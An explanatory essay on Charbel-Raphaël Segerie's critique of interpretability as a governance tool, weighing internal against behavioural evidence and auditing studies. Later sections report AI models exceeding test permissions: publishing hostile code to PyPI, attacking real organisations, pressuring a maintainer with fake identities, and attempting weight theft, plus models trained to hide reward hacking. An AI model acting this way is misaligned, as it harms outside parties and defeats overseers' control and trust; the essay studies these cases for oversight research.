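# Segerie's critique of interpretability as a tool for AI governance and coordination

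## What did Segerie argue about interpretability and governance?

Interpretability research explains what an AI model does by studying its internal computations. A large language model such as GPT-4 consists of a vast set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. An engineer learns almost nothing by reading the weights directly, so interpretability researchers look for structure in them and in the model's activity as it processes a sentence. Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the model, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a finished program. Much of this work involves looking for features, which are patterns of activity that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as "gun".

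Behavioural evaluation judges a model by its outputs and actions, without examining its internals. An evaluator gives the model questions or tasks, sometimes ones that tempt it to misbehave. Both interpretability and behavioural evaluation might provide evidence for people who make decisions about AI, such as legislators drafting a law or auditors checking a model against a standard.

In AI safety, a "theory of impact" is an account of the steps by which a line of research would reduce a risk. In one such theory, better interpretability lets auditors catch a model that hides its aims, regulators can then require the check, and dangerous models therefore stay off the market. A theory of impact can fail because one of its steps fails. Even if every step is sound, it can be a poor guide to what to work on if another approach would achieve the same result sooner.

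That second complaint was Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's most frequent one about governance. Segerie directs CeSIA, a French AI safety centre he co-founded in 2024, and teaches AI safety at universities in Paris. Before that, he ran bootcamps for newcomers to the field, and he says he steered too many of them into interpretability.

On 17 August 2023, Segerie published *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety debate takes place. He warned at the top that he had erred on the side of making his claims too strong so that readers would argue with specific points.

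### The list he was answering

The post began as a reply to Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022). Nanda, an interpretability researcher then at Anthropic, had collected 19 arguments he had heard for why the field matters, and later added a twentieth. He called them scattered, early-stage thoughts, and later said the list took him between one and three hours. Most of the entries are technical, but six relate to governance. The table lists these six with their rankings from a small discussion group that Nanda asked to score the original 19 arguments.

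| Entry | Proposed benefit | Place out of 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Coordination | Actors who can interpret each other's systems find it easier to trust one another | 19th |
| 6. Evidence about threat models | Real examples of failures that researchers have so far only theorised about could win over sceptics, and could help the field agree to slow down | 4th |
| 10. Norms | People come to expect that a company will interpret a model before deploying it | 12th |
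| 11. Regulation | Regulators can write better rules if they or the companies have tools for auditing models | 18th |
| 12. Cultural shift, first version | A field that understands its models better also understands how they fail | 14th |
| 13. Cultural shift, second version | A field that expects to understand its models notices how little it understands now | 16th |

Nanda took the last of these from Chris Olah, a founder of the mechanistic approach, who explained it with an analogy about bridges. People who have only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood may not know what to worry about in a bigger one, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis, they will notice when it is missing.

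The two entries most plainly about coordination and regulation scored lowest in a group that was discussing interpretability's benefits. Nanda called the scores "very off-the-cuff hot takes" and asked readers not to hold anyone to them. Entry 6 did well, but it combines several uses of the same evidence, and it's unclear from the scores whether people liked it for persuading outsiders or for telling researchers which dangers are real. Still, the ranking suggests that when Segerie turned to governance, he was arguing against some of the less popular arguments for interpretability, with entry 6 as the exception.

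### His answers

Segerie's case about governance is scattered across the post. The longest parts cover whether interpretability can predict future systems, whether it can catch a model that deceives its overseers, and what complete success would look like. His views on norms and regulation are in an appendix, where he goes through Nanda's entries in order and often gives them only a line or two. He describes his alternatives in another section, and claims in a separate one that coordination matters more than interpretability.

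Segerie replied to entry 5 with "Not the most direct way", a phrase he used repeatedly. He wrote that anyone who really wants coordination should help with AI governance and with outreach to experts. He thought the 2023 public statement on AI risk, which lab leaders and prominent academics signed, had already produced more coordination than interpretability probably ever would.

Segerie gave more attention to entry 6, in which Nanda hoped that real examples of "inner misalignment" would convince sceptics. Inner misalignment occurs when a model learns a different goal from the one its trainers intended. Segerie pointed out that AI systems could already bluff at poker, and that Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy, could already withhold information, so he did not know what it would mean to show a textbook case of inner misalignment to people without technical training.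 He also thought it would probably be too late by the time anyone had a real case of a deceptive model.

Segerie was much milder about the hope that such evidence would bring about a slowdown. He called it a good theory of change and objected only that interpretability is not the only way to show that a model is deceptive.

His answer on norms was "Not the most direct way. Evals, evals, evals", meaning evaluations of behaviour. He saw no need to wait for interpretability, because the field already roughly knew what companies ought to do. A recent survey had asked experts about fifty safety practices, and by his reading none involved interpretability. For regulation he referred the reader back to this answer. That is a thin response, because he did not ask whether the same tests would work both for norms, which influence companies that care what their peers expect, and for regulation, which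 has to deal with companies that would rather not comply.

Segerie thought technical outreach, interviews, standards and benchmarks were far more direct ways to change the culture of machine learning. In response to the second version of the cultural argument, he also said that interpretability probably had the opposite effect from the one Nanda hoped for, because people find it fascinating but still go on to build more capable systems in large labs. He suspected that *Distill*, a journal known for its beautiful articles on the insides of neural networks, had drawn people into machine learning and so sped up its development.

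### The argument underneath

Most of these replies are instances of a single argument, which Segerie did not write out in full. It goes roughly as follows.

1. The goal in question (a norm, a law, a slowdown, a more careful culture) can be reached by a shorter route than interpretability.
2. Safety research has too few people and too little money to take every route.
3. So the next researcher who cares about that goal should take the shorter route.

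Segerie supported the shorter route mainly by pointing to what auditors were doing in 2023. They prompted a model and checked whether its answers were acceptable. Interpretability had not helped anyone find jailbreaks, the prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and Segerie could not see how anyone would use it to audit GPT-4. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had caught a GPT model deceiving people, it would most likely have discovered the deception through ordinary prompting.

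Segerie based this argument on the technical objection that no feature is good or bad in itself. If a researcher finds a feature that looks like a gun, the model may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising guns. Segerie held that the properties worth worrying about are high-level abilities such as hacking, which an evaluator can test directly. If he was right, a regulator with a complete inventory of a model's features would still have to run the behavioural tests.

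Segerie stated the scarcity premise in his reply to another of Nanda's entries, which asked half-jokingly in what world understanding how these systems work could fail to help. He answered that resources are limited, so an hour spent on one thing can't be spent on another. He cited figures to suggest that the field was out of balance. At the end of the June 2023 round of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, 14 of the 16 research projects were about interpretability. Hackathons on the subject drew 3.12 times as many participants as hackathons on other subjects.

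These figures cover beginners, and they are weaker evidence than they seem. The organiser of that ARENA round objected in the comments that the final projects are meant to teach engineering and teamwork, so they are a poor guide to where people go on to work. Segerie was less confident that senior researchers were also over-represented in interpretability.

What follows from the argument, if it works, is a claim about priorities. Interpretability could help with all six of the governance goals on Nanda's list and the next researcher might still do more good elsewhere. Segerie accepted this. He called interpretability research commendable, said that some people should probably be doing it, and made an exception for anyone with a strong comparative advantage in it. (His suspicion about *Distill* is a different sort of claim. There he was suggesting that interpretability does harm, which would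 count against it even if researchers were plentiful.)

A more direct approach is better than interpretability only if it achieves the same goal and an additional person accomplishes more by working on it than on interpretability. Critics disputed that either condition was met. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher whom Segerie had quoted in support, replied that good safety evaluations will probably need interpretability, in which case the direct approach would depend on it.

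Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, criticized the comparison of value because Segerie had listed his alternatives without arguing for them. Ngo also thought most coordination research was shallow because it helps people act now but does little to help them act better in the long run. Segerie agreed that he had not made the positive case for governance and coordination work and said he hoped to do so in a later post. He added that most AI safety funding went to technical alignment and that governance was neglected by comparison.

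I think this is the largest gap in the argument as he first published it, because ranking two uses of a researcher's time requires examining both. Ngo also argued more generally that people rarely foresee the uses of basic science. Nanda later wrote that he largely agreed with Ngo and with Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who had described his team's interpretability work as a bet on new tools that other safety methods could build on.

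### Outreach, and what he would do instead

Segerie tentatively named outreach as his best theory of impact (ToI) for interpretability, in a section titled "So far my best ToI for interp: Outreach?" He found interpretability an engaging introduction to AI research and used it in his own classes, but he already had ten hours of material and saw no need for more. Interpretability also attracts junior researchers, though he thought most of them should then work on something else.

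Interpretability research also yields striking examples. Researchers had found odd strings of text, the best known being "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made language models behave strangely. Others had shown that a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello had formed an internal picture of the board, which helps to counter the view that language models merely parrot their training text. Segerie wondered, though, whether the model's skill at Othello should already have been enough to counter that view.

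The example Segerie rated more highly was showing an audience that nobody really knows how these systems work. This is very close to Nanda's second cultural argument, which Segerie rejected in the appendix. The two positions may be compatible, because Nanda was discussing the habits of the machine learning field and Segerie was discussing lectures to newcomers, but Segerie did not explain why ignorance should impress newcomers and not people in the field.

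His own list of better projects leaned heavily towards governance:

- "Scary demos", meaning staged or recorded cases of AI doing something dangerous. He wanted people to make these from existing models, and thought most of the labour lay in video editing, good stories and distribution.
- Benchmarks for dangerous capabilities.
- Definitions that policymakers could actually use.
- Technical work to make regulation robust, including new organisations that would specialise in auditing, licensing or monitoring.

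He also recommended monitoring models for signs of deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only because it is supervised, arguing that "AI coordination needs clear wins". He judged that two makers of educational videos, Rob Miles and the channel AI Explained, had plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. He gave no estimate to support this.

### How he marked his own work

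Each year, LessWrong's users review older posts and vote on which have lasted. Raemon (2024) opened the 2023 round on 4 December 2024 in *The 2023 LessWrong Review*. Segerie reviewed his own post, probably in the last days of 2024 or early January 2025, since he linked to an announcement of CeSIA dated 20 December. According to *Voting Results for the 2023 Review*, the post came 26th, which placed it among the fifty that the site displays as its best of the year.

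Segerie gave each of his claims a probability range. He was grading his own work, but he was critical of it. He gave 70 to 90 per cent to the claim that outreach was the best theory of impact for interpretability. Even a rough introduction to the subject still engaged his students more than carefully prepared sessions on risks and solutions. But he now saw two rivals to outreach: controlling models by intervening on their internal activity, and plain scientific understanding, whose value he said he had been dismissing.

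Segerie rated his alternatives highest. He put scary demos, capability benchmarks and usable definitions above 90 per cent, and called the demos tremendously valuable over the previous year. He withdrew his warning against making models more dangerous for a demonstration, because he had come to think researchers can usefully build misbehaving models under controlled conditions, at least for another year or two. He put the two video makers lower, in the middle band of 30 to 70 per cent, and admitted that he would need numbers.

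Segerie gave demonstrations a high mark, which seems to conflict with a comment he made at around the same time. Anthropic had reported that its model Claude, in an artificial set-up, sometimes tried to steal its own weights when it had an easy opportunity. Segerie wrote that the field now had a few clear examples of this kind "and nobody seems to care". He may have thought the demonstrations had moved specialists and officials but not the public, though he didn't say.

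In 2023 Segerie argued that once interpretability became useful, it would be too dangerous to publish, because the same insights would help developers build more powerful systems. This mattered for governance, since secret evidence can do little to persuade a legislature or a rival company. He later withdrew the claim almost entirely, giving it a probability of less than 10 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, a method for separating a model's tangled activity into features, had worked much better than he expected, and he thought they could become useful for safety without adding much to what models can do.

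Segerie placed his statement that auditing for deception with interpretability was "out of reach" in the middle band, as a little too strong. He proposed saying instead that auditing for deception is currently much simpler without interpretability. He noted that the early audits that mattered had relied on behaviour, including a small demonstration by the evaluation group Apollo Research that used only prompts.

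He put the general claim, that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability they can probably do better without it, in the same band. He still considered it basically right, because he could not name one mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task with a practical aim. But he was no longer confident that it would stay right, so the first premise of his governance argument describes only the tools of early 2025. His view on coordination had hardly changed: "if you want to achieve more coordination, just work on coordination."

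## Can evidence from inside a model persuade policymakers that it is dangerous?

Segerie questions both what a finding about a model's internals proves and whom it would convince. A minister with ten minutes to hear the evidence may not understand a sound result, but may be impressed by a striking picture of a neural network that proves very little.

### What a finding proves

Segerie's gun example is about whether a feature can prove that a model is dangerous. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that becomes active whenever a model processes a picture or description of a gun. An image classifier for airport baggage would need such a feature to do its job. So would a chatbot that tells anyone how to build an untraceable rifle, and a chatbot that refuses, since it has to recognise requests about guns to turn them down. The researcher has learned only that the model represents guns, as all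 three do. To find out whether a chatbot would help or refuse, she has to ask it for the instructions and see what it does.

Segerie compared features to atoms, because the danger of individual atoms is a poor guide to the danger of the substance they form. He thought the same was true of more worrying properties, such as situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of what it is and where it is running. This awareness would probably consist of ordinary pieces such as the date, a location and what the model's users currently need. None of these would alarm an inspector, and removing them would make the model worse at its work.

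But researchers also trace circuits, which are chains of features that lead from a prompt to an answer. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei gives an example from Anthropic, the company he runs. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model's "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, which combines with the idea of a capital to produce "Austin". A similar trace from the gun feature to a refusal would be some evidence that the model refuses.

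This weakens the gun example, though perhaps only slightly. A researcher can label a circuit as the one for refusals only because she has watched the model refuse. The trace also covers only one prompt, and a cleverly worded request might take another path through the model.

Segerie also considered a far more complete map that would show all of a model's abilities, including coding and hacking. He asked, "Isn't this just regular evals?" He pointed out that interpretability experiments almost always begin with prompts that bring out the ability in question, so researchers have already run something close to a behavioural test before they look inside the model.

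That objection works well for abilities a model displays when asked, but less well for anything it conceals. Segerie came close to admitting this in his appendix, where he rejected one interpretability method because deception, by definition, makes no difference to a model's outputs. If that were strictly true, behavioural tests couldn't find deception either. He presumably meant that a deceptive model behaves normally on ordinary prompts, so testers have to find the unusual prompts on which it doesn't.

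### Whom it convinces

Segerie accepted that some results from inside models are useful for outreach. One was Othello-GPT, a small model that had formed an internal representation of the Othello board. When researchers altered that representation, the model's choice of moves changed to match. Segerie doubted that anyone needed this result, given how well the model already played. But a model might produce legal moves from memorised patterns, and the editing experiment makes that explanation much harder to believe. Still, the experiment is evidence about whether a model has some understanding of its subject, and a legislator could accept that it does without thinking it dangerous.

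Researchers came across SolidGoldMagikarp, an odd string of text that made language models misbehave, while examining how models store their vocabulary. But what persuades people is the models' behaviour, because anyone could ask a chatbot to repeat the string and watch it fail without knowing anything about stored vocabulary. Segerie gave the example only an honourable mention, as a sign that models can produce results nobody expects.

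Segerie preferred the message that nobody really knows how these systems work, which doesn't depend on any particular finding. This is awkward for interpretability researchers, because each success makes the message slightly less true. Segerie also worried that partial success would create a false sense of understanding. He recalled spending five hours studying the mechanisms of a simple model and being far too pleased with what he had learned.

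Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* (2025), by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, argues more generally against relying on internal evidence. Greenblatt calls evidence legible if people beyond a small group of specialists can follow it and find it convincing.

Greenblatt imagines that researchers have trained an add-on to a model that honestly reports what the model expects to happen. The model proposes an action that, according to the add-on, would have very bad consequences, probably not by accident. But no human can see how the action would cause harm, even after hearing an explanation. Greenblatt doubts that this would prompt a strong response, even if excellent theory and experiments supported the add-on. He has the same doubt about a deception probe, a detector trained on a model's internal activity, even if it fires more often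 when researchers offer the model a fake chance to escape. He argues that, to justify drastic action, the evidence must "bottom out" in behaviour that many people can understand.

He allows quite a few exceptions:

- Internal methods could lead researchers to an input on which the model does something plainly terrible. They would have to be careful, because with enough searching they might make any model look bad.
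- Internal evidence could support one reading of a suspicious act, so long as the case didn't depend heavily on it.
- It could carry more weight if what researchers read inside the model also predicted how the model behaves.
- Specialists inside a company might believe the evidence and change their own plans, even if their superiors would not pay for anything drastic.
- Researchers could use a reliable detector to try out ways of preventing misalignment, without having to convince anyone else.
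- The evidence could trigger a commitment that a company had already made.

Agreeing in advance how to respond to evidence looks like the most promising approach for governance. A company might sign a contract to withdraw a model if a specified detector fires. The persuading would then happen before anyone knew the result, when people who expect the detector to fire and people who don't could both accept the terms. Both groups would still have to trust the detector. Greenblatt likens such a contract to a bet between them.

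Greenblatt is judging how people would react, and he cites no experiment on the question. People do act on evidence they can't interpret, as when a patient agrees to surgery because of a scan she can't read. But doctors have decades of experience with what happens to patients with similar scans. Researchers would need a comparable record for deception probes, with many cases in which a reading correctly predicted what a model later did. Such a record would fit Greenblatt's exception for internal evidence that predicts behaviour, which suggests his claim is partly about how new these methods are.

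Evidence from a model's behaviour might not persuade policymakers either. In his review of his own post, Segerie cited an argument by Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research, that decision-makers may remain unsure even after a model is caught misbehaving. A sceptic can blame the misbehaviour, perhaps correctly, on a badly worded instruction or an unrealistic test.

### Scheming or confused

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has the best reply to Segerie here, because it starts from this uncertainty. Suppose a model inserts a security hole into the code of an important monitoring system. The team wants to know whether the model was "scheming" or just "confused". The developer needs to raise the alarm and make sweeping changes if the model was scheming, but can make a smaller repair if it misunderstood the task.

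Unlike the gun example, where one internal feature was compatible with several kinds of behaviour, this case involves one piece of behaviour that could have several internal causes. A regulator who sees only the behaviour may not know how worried to be. The DeepMind team hopes only to gather enough evidence about a single incident to "incriminate or exonerate" the model, not to prove that a model is safe in general. The team accepts that such evidence would not be enough to make people respond well to a warning, but thinks it would help.

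Anthropic faced this question about its own Claude models after disclosing in July 2026 that they had gained access to outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning kept referring to the internet as a simulation. It had changed this view by September, when it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

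The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a package containing hostile code on PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. To find out whether the model had really mistaken the internet for a simulation, Anthropic's researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident to a separate copy of it. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded in about 1 per cent of its steps that it was dealing with real systems.

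The researchers also replayed the incident from just before the model committed to the upload, adding signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of these replays, up from about 11 per cent. But it still acted outside the test environment in roughly 45 per cent of replays, about as often as before. It abandoned the upload in every replay only when the researchers inserted a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet.

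All of this evidence comes from behaviour. Anthropic's interpretability tools provided vaguer evidence. One produces written descriptions of the model's internal activity, which sometimes include fabricated details. The other scores how closely that activity resembles the activity that usually precedes a given word. Together, their results "weakly suggested" that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state indicated.

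Anthropic wrote that it trusts a model's stated reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The ranking is odd, because the mistake in July came from taking the stated reasoning at face value. But it suggests that these interpretability tools are still some way from supporting a serious accusation by themselves.

Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, interpreting the evidence to justify carrying on, rather than scheming or simply being confused. It found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. The DeepMind team seems to be right that the cause of an incident matters, since what a company blames determines whether it fixes a network setting or changes the model's training. In this case, though, Anthropic found the cause mostly through replays and questions.

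### How interpretability enters policy arguments

People use interpretability to make different arguments in policy debates, and the differences matter for Segerie's critique. Some offer a finding as proof that a model is dangerous, some cite the general ignorance of how models work as a reason for caution, and others want governments to pay for research.

Amodei's prediction about proof directly opposes Greenblatt's. He wrote that truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI did not yet exist, and that interpretability was the most likely source of a "smoking gun" because outward behaviour is a poor guide to deceit. He compared questioning a model about its intentions to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. He doubted that even companies in democratic countries could agree to slow down, given the money at stake, but thought such evidence might make it "just barely possible".

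Amodei may be right about where researchers would find such evidence, and Greenblatt may also be right that outsiders would need to see it confirmed in the model's behaviour. They disagree more sharply about cases where the only evidence is internal. Amodei doesn't explain how that evidence would convince a legislature.

Amodei's argument from ignorance is easier to follow. He considers it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to know nothing about how systems so central to the economy and national security work. But his conclusions for the law were fairly mild. He opposed making companies inspect their models' internals, at least for now, because it was unclear what such a law should require. He preferred requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including any use of interpretability. He also supported restrictions on chip exports to China, partly because a lead over China would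 give interpretability time to mature.

The same ignorance can support a case for using AI more widely. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, warns that officials won't adopt systems they find unpredictable. It recommends that the US government fund interpretability research, work with companies and research groups to find and fix weaknesses in high-stakes systems, and favour interpretable systems when it buys AI. The memo presents slower deployment as a drawback because the country might fall behind its rivals.

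The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 also called for government investment in interpretability and in research on controlling AI systems and making them robust. A government can support such research because it wants dependable AI for its armed forces, without believing that any existing model is dangerous. Funding for interpretability is therefore poor evidence that findings from inside a model have persuaded anyone that it is dangerous.

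To favour interpretable systems, buyers need a way to rank them, but the FAS memo's author concedes that defining a ranking is currently difficult and that standard measures may be premature. Segerie's objection about scarce resources applies to the memo's request for research funding. His gun example doesn't, because it concerns what a feature proves about a model, which isn't at issue in a funding request.

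### What officials responded to in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its most serious case of AI misconduct through a network alert. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published the following month, Mythos 5 had been trying to solve a cybersecurity exercise with internet access on and the developer's safeguards off. It tried to sneak malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's human maintainer, who refused to accept it.

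AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm in the real world, but wrote that it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly outside a laboratory scenario without specific prompting. Readers don't need to know anything about neural networks to understand what the model did.

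The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests in response to what it had seen, then resumed most of its work around the start of October after tightening internet access and monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It also looked for the same conduct in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra attempted such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, though only against simulated targets.

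Shlegeris's doubt applied here too. AISI could not say when Mythos 5 had understood that it was dealing with real people, and called its early analysis "a mixed picture". Some test instructions also contained errors, which led the model to think it could not solve the exercise within the rules. AISI still paused its tests without first settling what the model had believed.

In a later study by the institute's researchers, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and questioned the model. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers likewise advised evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning describes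 the situation as a simulation. Officials who follow that advice have less need to look inside a model before they respond, although they may still want to do so when choosing a remedy.

In October the European Commission's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about intrusions by their models, after judging the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's had attacked three organisations in the tests described above. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen on the topics of the requests: "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

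Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or slip to January. The Commission has not confirmed this. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The incidents' effect on policy is easy to overstate. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic had "rattled policymakers". CyberScoop noted that one set of incidents became public on the day the White House met the leading AI companies to preview a framework for testing models before release. Officials must have begun work on that framework earlier, so the timing isn't evidence that those disclosures prompted it.

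The British and European responses fit Greenblatt's view that behaviour is what persuades people, but they are a weak test of it. Officials were responding to break-ins at real organisations and an attempt to deceive a real programmer, which would probably have mattered more to them than a suspicious reading from a probe, regardless of which kind of evidence they find easier to follow. A fairer test would compare how officials respond to internal and behavioural evidence of the same misconduct.

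## Can regulation and audits rely on tests of behaviour alone?

Segerie based his case that regulators need not wait for interpretability partly on a survey of 50 safety practices, and he was right that none of the practices mentions interpretability by name. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society how far they agreed with 50 statements. Of the 51 who replied, 98 per cent agreed that companies should test models for dangerous capabilities, and the same share wanted outside audits before release. The statement closest to interpretability is that companies should use "state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques", which could include it.

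But the researchers wrote the statements, drawing on companies' existing and planned practices, published proposals and conversations with experts, so leaving interpretability out wasn't the respondents' choice. When asked what was missing, one respondent proposed "mandatory interpretability standards". That is very little support, but the survey doesn't show how the other experts would have rated the idea, because they weren't asked to rate it.

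The survey also counts against Segerie's claim that the field already roughly knew what companies ought to do. Its researchers held a workshop for the people they had invited, and the participants listed questions that still needed work, including how to test "in a falsifiable way" whether an AI system is aligned, meaning it pursues the aims its developers intended. Experts agreed that somebody should audit models, but they did not yet know how an auditor would check for alignment.

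### False assurance

Segerie also worried that published research could give a false sense of understanding, and he thought it very hard to tell which findings are solid. One of his examples was pixel attribution, a group of methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a model to its answer. Earlier research had found most of these methods misleading. He also suspected that large labs do some safety research to make their work on more capable systems look legitimate. A regulator who accepted an impressive diagram as proof of safety would help them do this.

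A later paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), supports the warning. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to social emotions. The paper argues that interpretability has the same problem, because several of its main methods, including probes and sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned anything, so an explanation in terms of learned concepts must be wrong.

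Findings about trained networks can be unreliable too. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues argue that outsiders can't certify findings while the field has no standard way of checking them.

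An auditor can partly guard against over-interpretation by running the same tool on an untrained network and distrusting any explanation that appears there too. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to go further by testing each finding against explicit alternatives and stating the margin of uncertainty. If a regulator required such checks, much of Segerie's worry about over-interpretation would apply only to careless work, but his worry about motive would remain.

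Behavioural tests can also give false assurance, if a model knows how to pass them.

### Testing whether developers understand their models

Evan Hubinger told Segerie that good safety evaluations would probably need interpretability. He had already argued this more fully in *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (March 2023). His argument depends on the difference between what a model can do and what it is inclined to do.

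Hubinger trusts behavioural tests of capability much more than behavioural tests of alignment. If a model pretends that it can't write malware, testers can train it on examples of malware, and every training step pushes it towards better answers, so the pretence is hard to keep up. But a model that pretends to share its developers' aims is already giving the answers that training rewards, so more training does nothing to expose it.

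Evaluators have to outwit a capable adversary to catch a model that fakes good behaviour. Hubinger thinks it may be easier to avoid creating such a model, but he fears that regulation could make companies less likely to do so. If regulators settle on an outside auditor who sees only behaviour, people could come to equate passing the audit with being safe. Companies would then have little reason to find out whether their models were deceiving the auditor.

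Hubinger proposes examining the developer as well as the model. The developer would have to show that it understands what sort of model it has trained and why training produced that model. The standard would become stricter as behavioural tests showed the model to be more capable. He wants to keep those tests, partly because they might catch the first clearly deceptive model. He would accept any method that produces real understanding, and says he isn't asking for a standard based on mechanistic interpretability.

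The difficulty is in measuring understanding. Hubinger considered several approaches in the post and the comments below it:

- **Causal scrubbing.** This technique tests an explanation by scrambling the parts of a model's computation that the explanation treats as irrelevant. A developer could pass by claiming that every part matters.
- **Auditing games.** Investigators look for a flaw that somebody has planted in a model. Success shows that their tools work, but not that a developer understands its own model.
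- **Prediction.** The developer forecasts how its model will behave in new situations. It could do so by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either. Nor can testers stage the situations that matter most, such as a real chance to seize power.
- **Removing data.** The developer corrects a fault only by taking examples out of the training data, which suggests that it knows what the model learned from them. Retraining a large model for this purpose would probably cost too much.
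- **Explaining past failures.** The developer has to account for everything that has already gone wrong. This is only safe while the failures are small enough to recover from.

A regulator could now require an explanation after every serious incident. But Anthropic revised its first explanation of its July 2026 intrusions within about two months, so a regulator who had accepted that explanation would have credited the company with an understanding it didn't have.

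In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim than Hubinger's. They argue that nobody can fully establish alignment without interpretability, because alignment concerns what a model is optimising for. Even if they are right, current interpretability tools may add little to an audit.

### What auditors gain by looking inside

In 2025 Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. Those three could inspect the model's weights and search its training data for the source of its odd habits, while the fourth could only question the model. The exercise is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but it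 can't show how much of the difference came from seeing inside the model.

*AuditBench* makes a cleaner comparison because it adds one tool at a time. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

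The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best tool, a behavioural one, raised this to 58 per cent. In it, a helper model wrote many different opening passages, and the model under investigation continued them as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Two other behavioural tools also passed 50 per cent.

Interpretability tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but slightly lowered it on models that had received the more effective training against confessing. They rarely succeeded where other tools failed. With sparse autoencoders, the investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1, but with two of the behavioural tools it found the bias in 15.

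The investigator was partly responsible, because it often ignored or misread clues from the tools. A better investigator might get more out of the same evidence. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that researchers plant these behaviours with narrow training, so it is unclear whether a tool that finds them would also find behaviour that arose naturally.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) classifies behavioural techniques such as making a model finish a half-written user message as black-box methods, but notes that they require more than standard chat access. An outside auditor would probably have to ask the developer for that access.

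Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, point out another problem with such comparisons. An auditor who succeeds with an interpretability tool might have got the same information by asking the model a well-chosen question. To control for this, they trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. Some models explained their rule honestly, some had no training in explaining it, and some gave a false explanation. An AI investigator saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict others. The table shows the percentage of predictions it got right.

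| What the investigator had | Honest explanations | No training to explain | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Ten decisions and the model's own explanation | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Ten decisions and the best internal method | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Ten decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |

Asking the model worked best when the model was honest, but was worse than not asking when it lied. The best internal method, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced the decision, was useful in all three conditions. It is related to the attribution methods that Segerie had called misleading. Sparse autoencoders, which later made him more hopeful about interpretability, gave no reliable benefit.

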